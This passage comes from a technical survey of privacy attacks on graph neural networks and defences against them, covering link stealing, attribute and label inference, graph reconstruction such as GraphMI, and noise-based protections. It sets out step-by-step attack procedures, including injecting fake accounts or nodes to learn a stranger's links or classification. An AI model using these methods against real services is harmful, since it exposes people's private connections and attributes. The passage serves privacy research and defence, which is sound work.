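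| Extra knowledge | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed | COX2 | ENZYMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.929 | 0.874 | 0.867 | 0.630 |
| Shadow data | 0.965 | 0.942 | 0.885 | 0.832 | 0.747 |
| Known links | 0.973 | 0.954 | 0.947 | 0.939 | 0.882 |
| Known links and shadow data | 0.967 | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.866 | 0.741 |
| Features and shadow data | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.977 | 0.685 |
| Features and known links | 0.981 | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.987 | 0.891 |
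| All three | 0.977 | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.982 | 0.698 |

Known links help the attacker most. Adding shadow data to them lowers the attack's score because the two datasets usually have different numbers of classes, so the classifier can no longer compare posteriors entry by entry. An attacker who has both could ignore the shadow data.

Returning only the two largest probabilities is a weak defence. It lowered the AUC of the attack that uses known links from 0.973 to 0.958 on Citeseer, though the drop was larger on some chemical datasets.

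### Changing one node and watching the others

*LinkTeller* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021) considers a company in which one division, Bob, holds data on users' behaviour and another, Alice, holds their social connections. Alice may not share the connections, so she trains a GNN using them and lets Bob query it. Bob sends the features of a set of users, and Alice returns their predictions, computed with her private edges.

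LinkTeller lets Bob recover those edges.

1. Query the model about all $n$ nodes and store the answers.
2. Change the features of one node slightly, query again, and record how far every other node's output moves. Repeat this for each node.
3. Rank all pairs by this influence and predict links for the top $\hat{k}\, n(n-1)/2$ pairs, where $\hat{k}$ is Bob's guess at the share of pairs that are linked.

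If the model averages a node's feature with that of its only neighbour, raising the neighbour's feature by 0.1 raises the node's output by 0.05. Changing a node beyond the reach of the message passing has no effect on that output.

With two rounds of averaging, a node's output also depends on nodes two steps away. If $a$ is linked to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, raising $b$'s feature by 0.1 changes $a$'s output by 0.042, and raising $c$'s by 0.1 changes it by 0.017. The attack therefore ranks the pairs instead of treating any change as a link. Wu and colleagues report that a wrong guess at $\hat{k}$ reduces the attack's success only slightly.

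The two attacks need different access. An attacker who compares posteriors only has to read the model's outputs for two nodes, and may be able to request them by account number. LinkTeller needs no known links or shadow data, but the attacker must have the nodes' features and be able to submit altered versions, and the model must rerun over the private edges each time. A service that returns predictions only for stored accounts would block LinkTeller. Returning only labels would probably block most of the attack too, since a tiny change in features rarely flips a label.

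Lou and colleagues point out another weakness of attacks based on influence. If a stranger follows one of the users between two queries, the new connection changes the outputs, and the attacker may infer a link that doesn't exist. They discuss a later attack that measures influence by injecting nodes, but LinkTeller has the same weakness whenever Alice's graph changes between queries.

### Would the features have been enough?

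People with similar features are often connected, so an attacker who has those features could guess many links without the model. As with hidden attributes, only the improvement over that guess counts as a leak.

He et al. report an AUC of 0.878 on Citeseer for an attacker who has only the features. That result seems to exclude the model's posteriors, which alone gave 0.959, so the model did reveal more about the links than the features did on that dataset. But when He et al. compared several distances for an attacker with features and no known links or shadow data, the distance between features did best on six of the eight datasets. On those six, comparing the victim's posteriors would have given that attacker worse results.

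Class labels alone can also predict many links. In Cora, 81% of edges join papers of the same class. If its seven classes were equally large, two random papers would share a class about 14% of the time. Predicting a link whenever two papers share a class would then be correct for about 83% of a test set with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. A posterior reveals the likely class, so high accuracy in such a test doesn't show that the attack detected the edge itself.

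*Large Language Models for Link Stealing Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Guan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct comparison. The table shows the accuracy of attackers who knew some of the links. The attacks in the first three rows use a small neural network as the classifier.

| What the attacker uses | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 80.5% | 77.8% | 83.7% | 81.1% |
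| Posteriors | 87.3% | 90.9% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| Features and posteriors | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.7% | 91.2% |
| Language model with text and posteriors | 90.3% | 93.3% | 94.1% | 97.5% |

Adding posteriors to the features improved accuracy by 3 to 10 points. On PubMed, posteriors alone did slightly worse than features alone. These gains are much smaller than the margin above 50% accuracy, which is how such results are often presented.

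For the last row, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an open language model. They gave it the titles, abstracts and posteriors of two papers and asked whether the papers were linked. For the case where the attacker knows no links, they trained the model to judge whether two papers belong to the same category, then asked it about links. This approach scored 88.3% on arXiv, compared with 77.8% for the best measure of distance between posteriors, but showed almost no improvement on Cora or PubMed.

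A language model can process posteriors of any length, so one attack model can work on several graphs. After training only on arXiv, the attack model scored 89.9% on Cora, higher than the older methods trained on Cora itself.

It is unclear how much of this success comes from the GNN, because a language model that reads two abstracts can often guess whether one paper cites the other. Guan and colleagues didn't test their model on the text without the posteriors, so the last row doesn't measure how much the victim GNN leaks.

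This objection applies much less to LinkTeller. Two papers can have identical features and belong to the same class, but if no short path connects them, changing one paper's features has no effect on the model's output for the other.

Another way to isolate the leak is to run the same procedure on two graphs that differ in a single edge. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) does this for programs that release an artificial version of a private graph. The attacker has to tell which of the two graphs the program started from. One attack checks whether the edge appears in the released graph, and others examine only the surrounding structure. Because the two original graphs are otherwise identical, similarity between the nodes can't explain a successful attack. The same design would suit GNN classifiers.

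### Equal samples and sparse graphs

He et al. tested their attacks on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, as is common. Real graphs have far more unlinked pairs than linked ones. Cora, for example, has 5,429 edges among about 3.7 million pairs, or roughly 670 unlinked pairs for every linked one.

With the clustering threshold, the basic attack found 96.6% of the links in Cora's balanced test set, and 77.7% of its predicted links were real. It therefore wrongly flagged about 28% of the unlinked pairs. At these rates, it would find about 5,200 real links in the whole graph and report a million false ones, so only about one prediction in 200 would be right.

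He and colleagues prefer AUC partly because it doesn't depend on the proportion of linked pairs. For the same reason, an attack with a high AUC can still produce a million false alarms.

Balanced tests can also understate the value of an attack. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, LinkTeller was only 77.8% accurate on Cora, compared with 86.5% for the best posterior distance. They also report an F1 score, which combines the share of links found with the share of predicted links that are real. If their test pairs were balanced, as the other results suggest, the accuracy and F1 score imply that LinkTeller found about 55% of the links and predicted almost no false ones. On PubMed, where its accuracy was 55.5%, it found only about 11% of the links by the same calculation, again with almost no false ones. On a sparse graph, an attacker might well prefer this to a method that finds nearly every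 link but also predicts many false ones.

If LinkTeller wrongly flagged even one in a thousand of Cora's unlinked pairs, it would report about 3,700 false links alongside 3,000 real ones. A balanced sample of a few thousand pairs is too small to measure such a low error rate accurately.

### From single links to whole graphs

Fu, Hong and colleagues test attacks on whole sets of connections in *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks*. Their attacker knows roughly how many edges the target graph has, scores every pair with an existing link attack, and keeps that number of top-scoring pairs. They measure the leak as the overlap between the true edges $E_T$ and the guessed edges $E_A$:

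$$\frac{|E_T \cap E_A|}{|E_T \cup E_A|}.$$

Comparing posteriors gave an overlap of 10.8% on the whole of Cora. The attacker guesses as many edges as the graph has, so about 19% of the guesses were correct, compared with 0.15% for random guessing. A strict cut-off makes the similarity attack far more precise than the clustering threshold does, but most of the reconstructed graph is still wrong, and its communities bore little resemblance to the real ones.

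An influence attack by Fu and colleagues recovered every edge in Cora and two other whole graphs, but it requires much more access than reading posteriors. The attack takes its influence score from a method that changes the neighbourhoods of the nodes it tests. The attacker is also assumed to know the exact number of edges.

### Hiding edges during training

Differential privacy for edges should prevent these attacks, but the protection depends on $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues found that two private versions of the GCN did not always resist LinkTeller when $\varepsilon$ was above 5. Fu and colleagues tested six methods, mostly at $\varepsilon = 7$, against attacks on 100-node parts of each graph. The table shows four of these methods on Cora, along with PGR, the defence they propose.

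| Protection | Overlap, similarity attack | Overlap, influence attack | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 100% | 83.4% |
| EdgeRand | 25.5% | 96.2% | 74.0% |
| LapEdge | 26.1% | 72.2% | 61.6% |
| Eclipse | 18.6% | 29.5% | 72.5% |
| GAP | 4.6% | 1.5% | 59.5% |
| PGR | 3.0% | 0.8% | 83.4% |

EdgeRand fails because it uses randomised response, which flips each entry of the adjacency matrix with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. At $\varepsilon = 7$ this is about 0.09%, which on Cora adds some 3,300 false edges and removes about five real ones. The false edges reduce the model's accuracy, while nearly all the private edges stay in the graph. GAP instead adds noise to the sums over neighbours, which protects the edges well but loses much of the benefit of using a graph.

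PGR, short for Private Graph Reconstruction, trains the final model on an artificial graph that contains none of the original edges.

1. Train a GNN on the private graph and store its predictions for the unlabelled nodes.
2. Start a new graph with the same nodes and no edges.
3. Train a new model on it for one step. Then use the meta-gradient to find the edge whose addition would bring the new model's predictions closest to the stored ones, skipping every edge in the private graph.
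4. Add that edge and repeat until the new graph is large enough.

This method is nearly the reverse of Metattack, because it picks edges to help the trained model. On Citeseer, a new graph with 30% as many edges as the original gave comparable accuracy. Across three types of GNN and three graphs, accuracy fell by at most 0.87% in relative terms, which is more than the 0.1% given in the paper's introduction.

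PGR also bears on the objection about similar nodes. On 500 linked and 500 unlinked pairs from Cora, it cut the influence attack's accuracy from 100% to 49.7%, no better than guessing, but the similarity attack's accuracy only from 84.9% to 66.1%. The PGR model had never used a private edge for message passing, so part of the similarity attack's success probably comes from similarity between linked papers. Some information could still have reached the model through the stored predictions, which came from a model trained on the private graph.

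For the same reason, PGR on its own offers no formal guarantee. Fu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method, infers the artificial edges, and then rules them out as private ones. The overlap rose by at most 0.4 points. This was a mild test, because ruling out a small share of the possible pairs was unlikely to help much.

### Disguising neighbours in the answers

GRID adds a noise vector to some of the posteriors a trained model returns, without changing the model. The noise must not change the most probable class, the probabilities must still add up to 1, and the absolute changes can total at most a budget $\theta$.

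With $\theta = 0.4$, for example, the owner could change (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). This keeps the predicted class the same but doubles the Manhattan distance to the neighbour at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) from 0.2 to 0.4.

Lou and colleagues make neighbours about as similar as nodes that are, say, three steps apart. If they made neighbours as different as possible, an attacker who knew this could look for unusually different pairs. They add noise only to a set of core nodes that includes at least one end of every edge they need to disguise, because changes to both ends could cancel out. On PubMed, 3,201 of the 19,717 nodes were enough, which cut the computing time from about 12.5 hours to less than two.

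With $\theta = 0.4$, GRID lowered the AUC of the basic attack on Cora from 0.930 to 0.685. Model accuracy didn't change, because its noise never changes a predicted label. However, honest users lose some information about how confident the model is.

GRID was less effective against LinkTeller. On Cora, the share of links found fell only from 85.0% to 74.8%, while the share of correct predictions fell from 83.4% to 57.9%. Lou and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the disguise was based on three steps and trained a classifier accordingly. This attacker found 76.3% of the links, but only 59.8% of its predictions were correct. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may exist.

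An attacker facing GRID could simply ignore the disguised posteriors and infer links from the features alone. On Citeseer, an attacker who knew the features and some of the links had an AUC of 0.711 under GRID, while features alone gave 0.878 in earlier tests by He and colleagues. The two studies sampled the graph differently, but the gap suggests that the attacker would have done better without the posteriors. GRID can hide what the model adds to such an attacker's knowledge, but it can't reduce the attacker's success below what the features already allow.

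## Inference of attributes and group properties, and graph reconstruction

Besides individual links, an attacker might want to learn other private facts about a graph, such as a user's gender, how experts labelled an account, whether most users are women, or the structure of the whole network.

| Target | What the attacker sees | How the attacker estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| A node's hidden attribute | The node's other features, with posteriors or internal representations | Tries values and keeps those that make the model confident, or trains a classifier on representations |
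| A node's label | The node's posterior, or labels nearby | Takes the most probable class, or a vote among neighbours |
| A statistic of the graph or of a group in it | Posteriors of many nodes, or one vector for the whole graph | Trains a classifier on graphs with and without the property |
| The graph itself | Weights, features and labels, or one vector for the whole graph | Adjusts a candidate graph until the model's outputs fit, or trains a decoder |

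An attribute is one of the model's inputs, while a label is what the model learns to predict. A good classifier is supposed to reveal labels, but its task doesn't require it to reveal attributes.

### Hidden attributes, with and without the model

Olatunji and colleagues, who found that querying a model generally added little, used feature propagation as their method without the model. It fills the gaps with random values, replaces each with an average over its neighbours, restores the known values and repeats. If a user's three friends have the values 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.67, which rounds to 1. (The printed algorithm multiplies by a matrix that gives differences between neighbours instead of averages, which is probably a slip.)

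The main attack that uses the model sends these estimates to a GCN and scores each output by its highest probability minus the average of the others. A posterior of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) scores 0.7, and one of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) scores 0.1. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, the attack fixes that node's estimate and then estimates the rest again. It relies on the model being more confident when it receives the true value.

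Olatunji and colleagues hid attributes of 100 training nodes per dataset. When the attacker knew none of the sensitive values, querying the model made the results for binary attributes worse by at most 4%. This result is the main support for their conclusion.

There were several exceptions. When the attacker already knew half of the sensitive values, querying the model improved feature propagation on Cora by 21%. For continuous attributes, attacks that queried the model had the lowest errors on PubMed, and on LastFM when the attacker knew no sensitive values. The model's outputs also helped considerably on Texas hospital records.

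The negative results are weak evidence that the models are safe, because a stronger attack might have found a leak that these attacks missed. A model may be most confident about a value that is typical of a class, even if that value is wrong for a particular person. Another attack, which trained a classifier on a shadow model's posteriors, did no better than guessing.

Evidence that a model leaks attributes therefore has to include a comparison with the best attack that has the same background knowledge but no access to the model. Claiming that the model doesn't leak them requires testing it against strong attacks or giving a formal guarantee.

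The risk may be greater when an owner releases the nodes' internal representations. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* (2020) tested this kind of access. The attacker uses a shadow graph to learn how representations relate to an attribute, then infers that attribute from the released representations. Dai and colleagues note that a small neural network can do this.

### Labels

An attacker can infer a node's label from the most probable class in its posterior. Other attackers take a majority vote among the neighbours' labels, or insert a node next to the target and read the model's prediction for it.

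A vote among neighbors' labels can correctly infer a node's label without any information from the model. In a homophilic graph like Cora, copying the label at the other end of a random edge would be right about four times in five. Label inference, like attribute inference, therefore needs to be compared with a baseline that doesn't use the model.

### What one vector reveals about a graph

A graph classifier compresses a whole graph, such as a molecule, into a single vector called a graph embedding. Owners sometimes share these vectors, for example by uploading them to a visualisation service, assuming that the compression removes private information. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this assumption with three attacks in *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021). In each, the attacker has a collection of similar graphs and can obtain their vectors from the same model.

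The property attack infers basic facts such as the number of nodes or the density of edges. To infer the number of nodes, for example, the attacker sorts the known graphs into bins by size and trains a classifier to predict the bin from the vector. With two bins, the classifier was right for 90.4% of graphs in DD, a set of protein graphs with 284 nodes on average. An attacker who always predicted the average size of the known graphs was right for 54.1%.

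Accuracy fell with more bins, and it was sometimes close to guessing when the model averaged the node representations. Averaging discards information about a graph's size. For example, two separate copies of a molecule, treated as one graph, have the same average as a single copy.

In subgraph inference, the attacker tries to determine whether the target graph contains a given subgraph. A GNN trained as part of the attack turns the subgraph into a vector, and a classifier predicts the answer from the element-wise difference between this vector and the target graph's vector. The best AUC on DD was 0.982, for subgraphs with 80% of the target's nodes. Results were weaker on NCI1, a dataset of molecules. Against a model that merges nodes into clusters, the AUC on NCI1 was 0.70 for subgraphs with 80% of the nodes and 0.64 for those with 20%.

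The pieces absent from the target came from other graphs in the same dataset, so the classifier may have learned only to recognise a general resemblance. A drug company worried about one chemical group would need a harder test that compares the same molecule with and without that group.

The third attack reconstructs the target graph. The attacker trains an auto-encoder on known graphs. Its encoder compresses each graph into a vector, and its decoder turns the vector back into an adjacency matrix. The attacker then fine-tunes the decoder on vectors from the victim model and applies it to the target graph's vector.

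The nodes have no natural order, so training must first match the nodes of each reconstructed graph to those of the original. The time and memory needed for this grow with the fourth power of the number of nodes, so doubling the size of a graph multiplies both by 16. This limits the attack to graphs with tens of nodes.

On the AIDS dataset, whose molecules have about 16 atoms each, the reconstructions scored up to 0.875 out of 1 for structural similarity. On the ENZYMES proteins, they scored between 0.65 and 0.70. Zhang and colleagues also report a similarity above 0.99 for the clustering of neighbours on two molecular datasets, but this statistic counts triangles, which are rare in molecules, so almost any molecule would score well. The attack recovers a graph with similar statistics, but not the atom types and not necessarily the right bonds.

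A simple defence is to add random noise to the vector before sharing it. With a standard deviation of 2, the noise greatly weakened subgraph inference but only slightly reduced the accuracy of graph classification.

### Properties of a group

A company may also want to keep facts about groups of its users secret. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Group Property Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, consider yes-or-no properties, such as whether a social network has more men than women, or more links between users of the same gender than between users of different genders. Their black-box attack has four steps.

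1. Sample many subgraphs from a graph the attacker has, some with the property and some without.
2. Obtain the posteriors for each subgraph's nodes from a shadow model and join them into one long vector.
3. Train a classifier to predict from this vector whether the subgraph has the property.
4. Apply the classifier to the victim's posteriors.

The attacker may have part of the victim's training graph, a different graph, or both. With part of the training graph, the attack's accuracy ranged from 62% to almost 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the model's internal representations gave almost no advantage over access to its output probabilities. The attack was much weaker with only a different graph. An attacker who learned from Facebook data correctly identified the more common gender on Pokec, a Slovak social network, at most 66% of the time.

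Removing the gender column would not necessarily protect against inference. In Pokec, gender has a correlation of 0.81 with height, which is also a feature, but only 0.25 with the label that the model predicts. Wang and Wang also found that groups influence the trained model to different degrees, so changing the mix of groups changes its outputs.

On Facebook data, the attack's accuracy was at most 60% when the two gender groups were equally large, and reached 100% when one was three times the size of the other. The attack failed almost completely against some eight-layer models. Wang and Wang also assumed that the shadow models had the same architecture and parameters as the victim model, which is generous for a black-box attacker.

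An attacker with part of the training graph may not need the model either. The partial graph from Pokec contained 20% of its 45,036 users. About 43% of all the users are men, so an attacker who counted the men and women in a random sample of 9,000 would almost certainly find more women. Wang and Wang's three main baselines don't include this count. Their experiments avoid the problem by testing the classifier on separate subgraphs, but a real attacker could still count the users in the partial graph.

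Differential privacy is not designed to hide such statistics, because removing one user from Pokec hardly changes the proportion of women. Wang and Wang found that adding noise to the training gradients worked against the attack on posteriors but protected only weakly against the attack on internal representations, even at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Adding noise directly to the representations or posteriors could reduce the attacks to guessing. In one such test on Pokec, the protected model was still 60% accurate on a two-class task.

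### GraphMI: searching for a graph that fits

GraphMI, first published in 2021, tries to recover every edge of the training graph. The attacker has the trained model's weights and the features and labels of the nodes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Model Inversion Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, give the full method and extend it to black-box access. The attacker looks for the adjacency matrix $A$ that minimises

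$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A, X)_i,\, y_i\big) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\left\lVert \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}} \right\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\,\lVert A \rVert.$$

The first term is small when the model, run on the candidate graph, predicts the true labels. The second favours edges between nodes with similar features, and the third favours graphs with few edges.

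Suppose a model averages each account's feature with those of its neighbours and predicts "plus" if the result is positive. An account has feature −0.2 and the label "plus". An edge to an account with feature 0.6 would explain the label, because the average would be 0.2. An edge to an account with feature 0.3 would also explain it, but an edge to one with feature −0.5 would not. Since the labels alone don't determine which of the first two edges is real, the attack favours the account with feature 0.3, which is more similar to the original account.

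1. Start with no edges and represent each possible edge by a number between 0 and 1.
2. Lower the loss by gradient steps, clipping the numbers to this range after each step.
3. Run the victim model on the resulting graph and score each pair of nodes by the similarity of their internal representations.
4. Sample edges according to these scores, using the number of edges expected for this kind of graph. Repeat 20 times and keep the sample with the lowest loss.

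The search closely resembles the projected gradient attack used for evasion, except that it looks for edges that make the predictions right instead of wrong.

The table shows the AUC for finding edges among equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. The last two graphs have no node features to compare.

| Attack on a GCN | Cora | Citeseer | AIDS | Political blogs | US airports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
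| Similarity of features, no model | 80.3 | 88.9 | 73.1 | – | – |
| Similarity of internal representations | 81.6 | 87.2 | 74.0 | 66.9 | 64.8 |
| GraphMI | 86.8 | 87.8 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 80.6 |

On Citeseer, comparing node features without using the model worked slightly better than GraphMI. The airport graph is better evidence of a leak from the model because it had no node features to compare. As with single-link attacks, an AUC from a balanced sample is a poor indicator of how many false edges a reconstruction of the whole sparse graph would contain.

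GraphMI almost perfectly recovered the 5% of edges that most influenced predictions, so a low average attack score doesn't mean that every edge is equally well protected.

An attacker who sees only predicted labels can estimate the gradient by changing the candidate graph slightly in random directions and comparing the model's error rates. With 10,000 queries, this gave an AUC of 84.5 on Cora, but only 66.7 on the airport graph. The service would also have to accept graphs that the attacker supplies, including edges with fractional weights.

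*Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes methods like GraphMI as optimisation-based, to distinguish them from attacks that train a separate network. *Model Inversion Attacks on Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2023) extended reconstruction to graphs with several types of nodes and edges.

GraphMI's preference for similar neighbours works poorly on heterophilic graphs, which Zhang and colleagues left for later work. *Beyond Homophily* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses these graphs with the MC-GRA attack. The attacker may have any combination of features, labels, internal representations and predictions, and searches for a graph that reproduces the available outputs at each layer. A version for heterophilic graphs favours edges between nodes with different predicted labels. Across nine datasets, the attacks improved on GraphMI's AUC, with the largest relative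 gains on heterophilic graphs.

Zhou and colleagues also found that leakage depends on how well the model's design suits the graph. In models built for heterophily, internal representations can reveal more about the edges than predictions do. Simply averaging several sources of evidence often did little to improve the attack and sometimes weakened it.

### Do language-model features leak more?

Node features from language models usually make a GNN more accurate. In *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, He, Wen and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether these features also make it leak more private information. They combined six ways of producing features with seven types of GNN, for 42 configurations, and used ten datasets of papers, products, social media users and other text.

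The attacker saw only posteriors and had some background knowledge. Two of the six attacks inferred links from the distance between posteriors, two inferred labels (by a neighbour vote and by an inserted node), and two inferred membership with shadow models. Leakage of all three kinds was generally higher with language-model features than with shallow ones, such as word counts and simple word vectors. Link and label leakage was similar across the language-model features, but membership leakage varied more.

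He and colleagues suggest that richer features separate nodes more clearly in the embedding space, where the model represents them. They examined this on Tape-Arxiv23, a graph of recent papers, using a GCN with features from Linq, a language model that encodes text. With these features, connected papers were closer together and unconnected ones farther apart than with shallow features. The gap between same-class and different-class pairs also grew, as did the gap in confidence between members and non-members.

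These measurements fit the explanation but don't establish it. They come from one dataset, one source of features and one type of GNN, and He and colleagues call the explanation only plausible. They also didn't vary the separation while keeping everything else fixed to see whether leakage changed with it.

For labels, much of the effect may come from better classification. On Tape-Arxiv23, a GCN was 55.4% accurate with shallow features and up to 72.3% with language-model features. An attacker who reads labels from the GCN's predictions will be right more often when the GCN is more accurate.

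The link results have a similar problem, because richer features may make it easier to detect that two papers share a subject, not that one cites the other. To tell these apart, researchers could remove some edges, retrain the model, and check whether the attack still predicts links between those pairs.

### The cost of differential privacy

He and colleagues tested differential privacy on the same combination of Tape-Arxiv23, GCN and Linq. At $\varepsilon = 5$, six ways of adding noise to the node features weakened the link, label and membership attacks to varying degrees, but significantly reduced the model's accuracy. Randomly changing edges weakened the link attack, and randomly changing labels partly weakened the neighbour vote. Both also reduced accuracy.

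The standard method for protecting labels keeps each one with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon} + k - 1)$, where $k$ is the number of classes, and otherwise replaces it with another class at random. With the 40 classes in Tape-Arxiv23, it keeps only about 6.5% of labels at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 79% at $\varepsilon = 5$.

Zhang and colleagues had measured the trade-off for GraphMI in 2022, by adding noise to the training gradients of a GCN on Cora.

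| Privacy setting | Model accuracy | GraphMI's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 80% | 87 |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 78% | 84 |
| $\varepsilon = 5$ | 65% | 72 |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | 48% | 60 |

Differential privacy was found to be unable to stop the GraphMI attack while keeping the model useful. But comparing node features without the model achieved an AUC of 80.3 on the same graph. At $\varepsilon = 5$, GraphMI scored lower than that, so an attacker would have done better by comparing features alone. This level of privacy reduced the model's accuracy by 15 points. Lowering GraphMI's AUC to 60 reduced accuracy by another 17 points and did not make the feature comparison any less effective.

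The 2026 tests also used attacks fixed in advance, so an attacker who knew about the noise might do better than the results suggest. A protected model should be compared with a simpler one. If noise pushes the Linq model's accuracy on Tape-Arxiv23 below 55.4%, the owner could get better predictions by returning to shallow features without noise, although this would give up the formal guarantee.

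## Attacks that combine tampering with privacy leakage

Most of the privacy attackers described so far only read the model's outputs, without changing the graph. An attacker who can also open an account and link it to someone else's can learn more, sometimes without querying the model about that person. Attackers can also use what they have learned to plan an evasion attack, or tamper with the mechanism meant to protect privacy.

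### Reading a label through a new neighbour

Suppose a payment company shows customers only the predictions for their own accounts. An attacker who wants to know how the model classifies a stranger opens an account with feature 0 and sends the stranger a small payment. If the stranger's feature is 0.6, the plain average gives the new account a score of 0.3, so the prediction is "plus". If it is −0.6, the prediction is "minus". Because the new account's own feature is 0, its prediction depends only on the stranger's feature and reveals the stranger's class.

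*Devil in Disguise* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of infiltration attack. It was one of the two label attacks that He and colleagues used in their 2026 audit of language-model features. It requires no known labels, unlike the other attack, which takes a vote among neighbours.

The attack depends on the model treating a neighbour's class as evidence that an account belongs to the same class. In a network where fraudsters mostly pay honest users, a new account linked to a fraudster might look honest. The attacker would therefore first have to learn how the model treats the neighbours of each class. The company could withhold predictions from accounts with a single neighbour, but the attacker could get round this by linking several of their own accounts together.

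### Stealing links with an injected node

In *Node Injection Link Stealing Attack* (NILS), Zari, Parra-Arnau and colleagues (2023) inject a node to find out who is connected to whom. They consider a service that returns the posterior of any stored account when given its number, and that lets users add a new account linked to an existing one. Such a service would block LinkTeller but not NILS.

1. Choose a target and a set of accounts that might be its neighbours. Query all of them and store the posteriors.
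2. Create a node with suitable features and have the service link it to the target.
3. Query the same accounts again.
4. For each account, add up the absolute changes in its posterior. Predict a link to the target if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a model scores three accounts by two rounds of plain averaging. Account $a$ is linked to $b$, and $b$ to $c$, and their features are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. An attacker who wants to find the neighbours of $a$ attaches a node with feature 2 to it. After the first round, the value at $a$ is 0.93 instead of 0.4, while $b$ and $c$ are unaffected. In the second round, $b$ averages in the new value, so its score is 0.61 instead of 0.43. The score of $c$ is still 0.45, so the attacker correctly concludes that $a$ is linked to $b$ and not to $c$. If the injected feature were 0, the score of $b$ would change by only 0.04, a quarter as much.

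Two rounds of message passing carry the signal to the target's neighbours and no further. But in a GCN, accounts one step further away can also shift slightly, because the new edge raises the target's degree, which changes the weights of its other edges. The threshold has to separate these small shifts from the larger ones.

Zari and colleagues tested the attack on GCNs for two networks of Twitch streamers and a network of Flickr images, each time with 500 randomly chosen accounts. The table shows the F1 score for different choices of the injected node's features.

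| Features of the injected node | Twitch, France | Twitch, Russia | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Highest value of each feature among nodes of other classes | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Copy of a confidently classified node from another class | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Copy of the target | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Copy of the target with a small change | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
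| All zeros | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| LinkTeller, no injected node | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

The fifth row uses LinkTeller's small change on an injected node, so comparing it with the last row isolates the effect of injection. Injection made a big difference on Flickr, made almost none on the French Twitch network, and gave a slightly worse result on the Russian one. The gains on Twitch therefore came from choosing extreme features. Those features are the easiest to notice, because they describe a streamer who plays every game and lives in every location. The result from copying a real node from another class better indicates what a careful attacker could achieve.

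These scores are also optimistic because Zari and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, which a real attacker couldn't calculate without knowing the links. The comparison with LinkTeller is still reasonable, because they gave both attacks an accurate estimate of how many links to look for. On Cora, where the model had trained on the same graph, the two attacks performed about equally well, both finding more than 99% of the links.

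The attack was weaker on deeper models. With three rounds of message passing instead of two, the share of predicted links that were real fell from 99.1% to 85.1% on the French network, and the share of links found fell from 99.6% to 81.6%. Zari and colleagues attribute this to the injected node's influence being diluted by many others. A third round also carries the signal strongly to accounts two steps from the target, so those accounts can look like its neighbours.

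Each injected node reveals the neighbours of only one target, so mapping all the links among 500 accounts would take about 500 new nodes. Zari and colleagues doubt that mapping an entire graph this way is practical. The attack suits someone who wants to know about a few particular people.

### Attackers who see only their own accounts

Zari and colleagues' attacker can still request a posterior for any account, an ability that Song, Kabir and Mehnaz (2025) remove in *GNNBleed*. In their example, a healthcare provider wants to know which other providers one of its patients sees. It registers a new patient, books an appointment with the provider it suspects, and examines the predictions for the accounts it controls.

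The attacker changes the features of a node it controls and measures the effect on the predictions it can see. One version uses the size of the change in predictions to estimate how far apart two nodes are. Another uses the direction of that change, since messages tend to alter nearby nodes in a consistent pattern. The attacker then ranks the possible neighbours and keeps the top ones, up to the number the target probably has.

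Song and colleagues also allow other people to change the graph during the attack, which can mislead LinkTeller. They report F1 scores of at least 0.8 on static graphs across four types of GNN. On changing graphs, their best score was 0.8, compared with about 0.2 for earlier methods.

They also object that the usual tests of link inference sample unlinked pairs at random. Most of these pairs are far apart, so even a crude attack can reject them. Few are people who share a friend but don't know each other, and these are much harder to distinguish from people who do. The drop in NILS's precision on three-round models fits this objection. Researchers should therefore report an attack's false alarms separately for pairs two steps apart.

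### Noise against injected nodes

Zari and colleagues defend against their own attack with LapGraph, which adds random noise to every entry of the adjacency matrix and keeps the largest entries as edges. The server does this before training and again whenever someone adds a node. All the posteriors then change between the attacker's two rounds of queries, so the changes at the target's neighbours no longer stand out.

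Adding noise directly to the posteriors would reduce accuracy much more. Replacing one posterior with another can change its entries by up to 2 in total, so the change across 500 accounts can reach 1,000. Standard Laplace noise would then have a scale of $1000/\varepsilon$, which is far too large for probabilities between 0 and 1.

In a shorter version of the paper, Zari and colleagues report that, on average, LapGraph made the attack about 72% less effective and reduced the model's performance by about 3.2%. These averages obscure a trade-off, because the attack's F1 score was close to zero only when $\varepsilon$ was small, while the model came close to its unprotected performance only at $\varepsilon \ge 7$. The Twitch classifiers also had F1 scores below about 0.4 without protection, so they had little performance to lose. Song and colleagues likewise found that the risk from their attacks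 remained significant at noise levels that kept the model usable.

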